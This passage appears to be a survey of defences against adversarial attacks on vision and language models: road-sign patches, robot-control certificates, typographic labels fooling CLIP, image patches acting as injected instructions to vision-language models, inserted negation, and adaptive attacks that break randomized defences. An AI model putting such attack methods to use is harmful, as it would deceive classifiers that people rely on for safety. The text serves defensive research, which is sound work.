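*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs. Against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of pictures with one normally trained classifier and 4.8% with another. Its masks often hid the symbol in the middle of the sign. With one of the classifiers, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

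The researchers then trained the classifiers on pictures covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra masking near the centre. The certified shares rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on unpatched signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

Some of this gain may not be desirable. The researchers write that masking the centre forces the classifier to rely on clues near the edge, but the edge of a speed-limit sign doesn't show the limit. A classifier might learn clues that just happen to match the label in this collection. It would then be certified to keep outputting "30" even if someone used a patch to turn the 3 into an 8, which is the kind of invariance failure that Tramèr and colleagues found in certified digit classifiers. The results don't show whether this happened, because the paper doesn't report how many speed-limit signs the retrained classifiers certified.

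#### Robots

A robot-control model outputs movements as numbers, which rarely match exactly from one masked picture to the next. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts a movement if it changes by no more than a set tolerance, whichever second mask is added. This proves that the movement is close to one the model would output with the patch hidden, but not that the robot will finish its task.

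In simulated patch attacks on four models, the robot finished the task with a certificate at every step in 62% to 94% of runs, depending on the model. The 94% is surprisingly high because the researchers set the tolerance so that about half of the attack-free calibration runs would exceed it. They also ran ten trials under each condition on a real robot arm, which succeeded in nine without a patch, four with a patch, and six with both the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes had a certificate at every step.

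### Models that answer in free text

PatchCleanser checks whether differently masked copies of an image get the same label. A vision-language model might answer "a dog on a lawn" for one copy and "a dog sitting on grass" for another, which mean the same thing but don't match word for word.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by having a second language model group answers by meaning. The program adds random noise to a picture many times, collects the answers and returns one from the largest group. In the simplest case, with two possible meanings, a share p of answers in the larger group guarantees the result against any image edit smaller than:

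R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an edit is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The program can only estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee also assumes the second model makes mistakes less than half the time and equally often in both directions.

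This certificate covers free-text answers, but its radius R is far too small for patches. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 90% of the answers agree, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A patch that covers 2% of a 224 × 224 colour picture and changes each value by 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 27, more than 80 times R.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) deals with patches that act as hidden instructions. It masks random parts of the picture and takes a majority vote across the answers, but only on whether they follow the attacker's instruction. *PDA* (2026) leaves the picture unchanged, asks the same question in several ways and combines the answers, but it offers no certificate of robustness.

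No published certificate appears to guarantee that a free-text answer will keep its meaning when an arbitrary patch is added to the image. Jain and colleagues call end-to-end certification an open challenge because existing methods mostly apply to a single component, such as the image encoder.

### Defences against written labels

Masking is harder to use against a written label, because the defender may want the model to read other text in the same picture. Most defences are designed to reduce the influence of all writing.

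*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. Like the other methods, it suppresses CLIP's reading heads, but it finds them differently. The program pastes random words onto 1,280 photographs, tests random directions in each head's output, and calculates which parts of the picture contribute most to each direction. A head gets a high score if these are mainly the parts with writing. The search takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. The program then stops the high-scoring heads from passing information about the picture to CLIP's class token.

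The table compares this defence with two others. Defense-Prefix learns from labelled examples an extra element to add to the caption, and *Dyslexify* selects attention heads by how much they attend to writing in the image. The figures are average accuracy across five CLIP models.

| Defence | Mixed pictures with misleading words | Sticky notes, first set | Sticky notes, second set | Words added by an image editor | Ordinary photographs |
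|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| *Dyslexify* | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

The new method has the best average score on every set with misleading words and lowers scores on ordinary photographs by half a point. The two sticky-note sets contain fewer than 200 pictures each, so differences of a few points on them mean little. The method isn't the best for every model. On the second sticky-note set, for example, ViT-L scored 68.9% with it and 72.8% with *Dyslexify*.

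The benefit nearly disappears in systems that answer questions in words. Liu and colleagues switched off the selected heads in the image encoders of seven such models, then asked the models about objects in pictures containing misleading text. The largest average gain was 1.7 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, went from 70.1% to 71.7%, and InternVL3.5-14B hardly changed.

They report no separate test of whether the models could still read text that the user wanted them to read. They could have measured this, because their questions came from the collection by Waseda and colleagues, which includes questions about such text. Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show whether a model can still read. *Dyslexify* hardly affected object recognition in ViT-B but reduced the model's score for reading printed words by more than half. Such a defence might suit a system that only sorts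 photographs, but not one that has to read medicine labels or street names.

### Training on negated pairs

Defending against inserted negation usually means making the model change its answer more readily. One approach is to train it on pairs of texts that differ by a small edit and have different labels. In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did poorly on the other set, while those trained on both did well on both.

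A model that succeeds on more pairs of the kind it was trained on hasn't necessarily learned a general rule. In 2020, William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman trained natural language inference models on similar pairs and found that they generalised no better than models trained on ordinary examples. Chen and colleagues used antonym swaps in both training and testing, so their results don't show whether balanced training teaches a general rule.

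The evidence from vision-language models is similar. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negation and reported a 28% improvement on multiple-choice questions with negated captions. However, they had designed both the training captions and the test, NegBench. ConCLIP is a tougher check because other researchers had trained it on negation before NegBench existed. It still did much worse on NegBench's harder search task when the description included a negation.

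Yoon and colleagues' retraining method transferred from one set of factual questions to five other datasets, including questions about pictures. But all six datasets used the same four negating expressions, so the result does not show whether the method transfers to new forms of negation as well as new subjects. A stricter test would train a model on "not" and test it on "hardly", "without" and "fails to".

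#### A certificate that also covers "not"

Certified defences for text can make the problem worse. Huang and colleagues guarantee that a classifier's answer will stay the same if up to r words are inserted, deleted or replaced. Their program deletes most of the words at random, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the most common answer.

For film reviews, the defence deleted a random 90% of the words from each copy of a review. If an attacker replaces two words, both are missing from 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the shortened copies, so the attack can affect only 19% of them. If all of those switched from "positive" to "negative", the lead of "positive" would shrink by 38 percentage points. Replacing two words therefore can't change the answer if the lead is larger than that.

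The guarantee for the typical film review covered two edits, one of which could be an inserted "not". The reviews average 231 words, so a single "not" will often leave the overall verdict unchanged, and the model is then right to keep its answer. But if the whole review were "The film was good", the same guarantee would require the same answer for "The film was not good", and one of the two answers would be wrong. Accuracy on unedited reviews also fell from 93.47% to 88.26%, the largest loss among the five datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment may depend more on single words such as "not" than the other tasks do.

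#### Why a filter can't catch "not"

Filters for suspicious text usually use a language model to measure how unlikely each word is. This works well against gibberish such as "zoning tapping fiennes". If the model gives "fiennes" a one-in-ten-million chance of following "tapping", the filter can reject the text without blocking many real reviews.

"The film was not good" is an ordinary sentence, so the fault lies in how the model responds to it. If "not" has a one-in-fifty chance of following "The film was", a filter strict enough to reject it would also reject a large share of honest reviews. Deleting "not" wouldn't help either, because that would reverse the sentence's meaning.

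A filter could still catch a clumsy insertion, such as the "not" that Karanam and Bhargav put at the start of sentences. If the defender has an earlier version of the text, the filter could also compare the two and flag the change.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. Without such a test, a defence may look strong only because the attack was designed for a different system.

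Cihang Xie and colleagues developed a defence that resized each photograph at random and added a random border, so that an attacker couldn't predict which pixels the classifier would receive. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked it by averaging the gradient over many random sizes and borders, much as Brown and colleagues had averaged over positions and sizes to compute their patch. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% with changes of about 8 brightness steps per pixel. They examined nine recent defences in all and found that seven worked by making gradients less useful to an attacker. Their adaptive attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

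Several of the results above come from attacks that were not designed to beat the defence. Saxena and colleagues report that their best road-sign classifier was right 85.7% of the time when patches were present, but they had computed those patches against the classifier without its masking defence. A proof that also covers attackers who design patches around the defence guarantees only 60.0%. Against the best possible patch, accuracy on the same pictures must therefore be between 60.0% and 85.7%. The tests of written labels give no such lower limit. They use words that were not chosen to defeat the defence, and an attacker who knew which heads were switched off could look for lettering that affects the model through other heads.

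### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their defences must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording is broad enough to include both an image patch and a "not" inserted to fool a model. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy under attack or require a certificate.

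These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car that misreads a stop sign.
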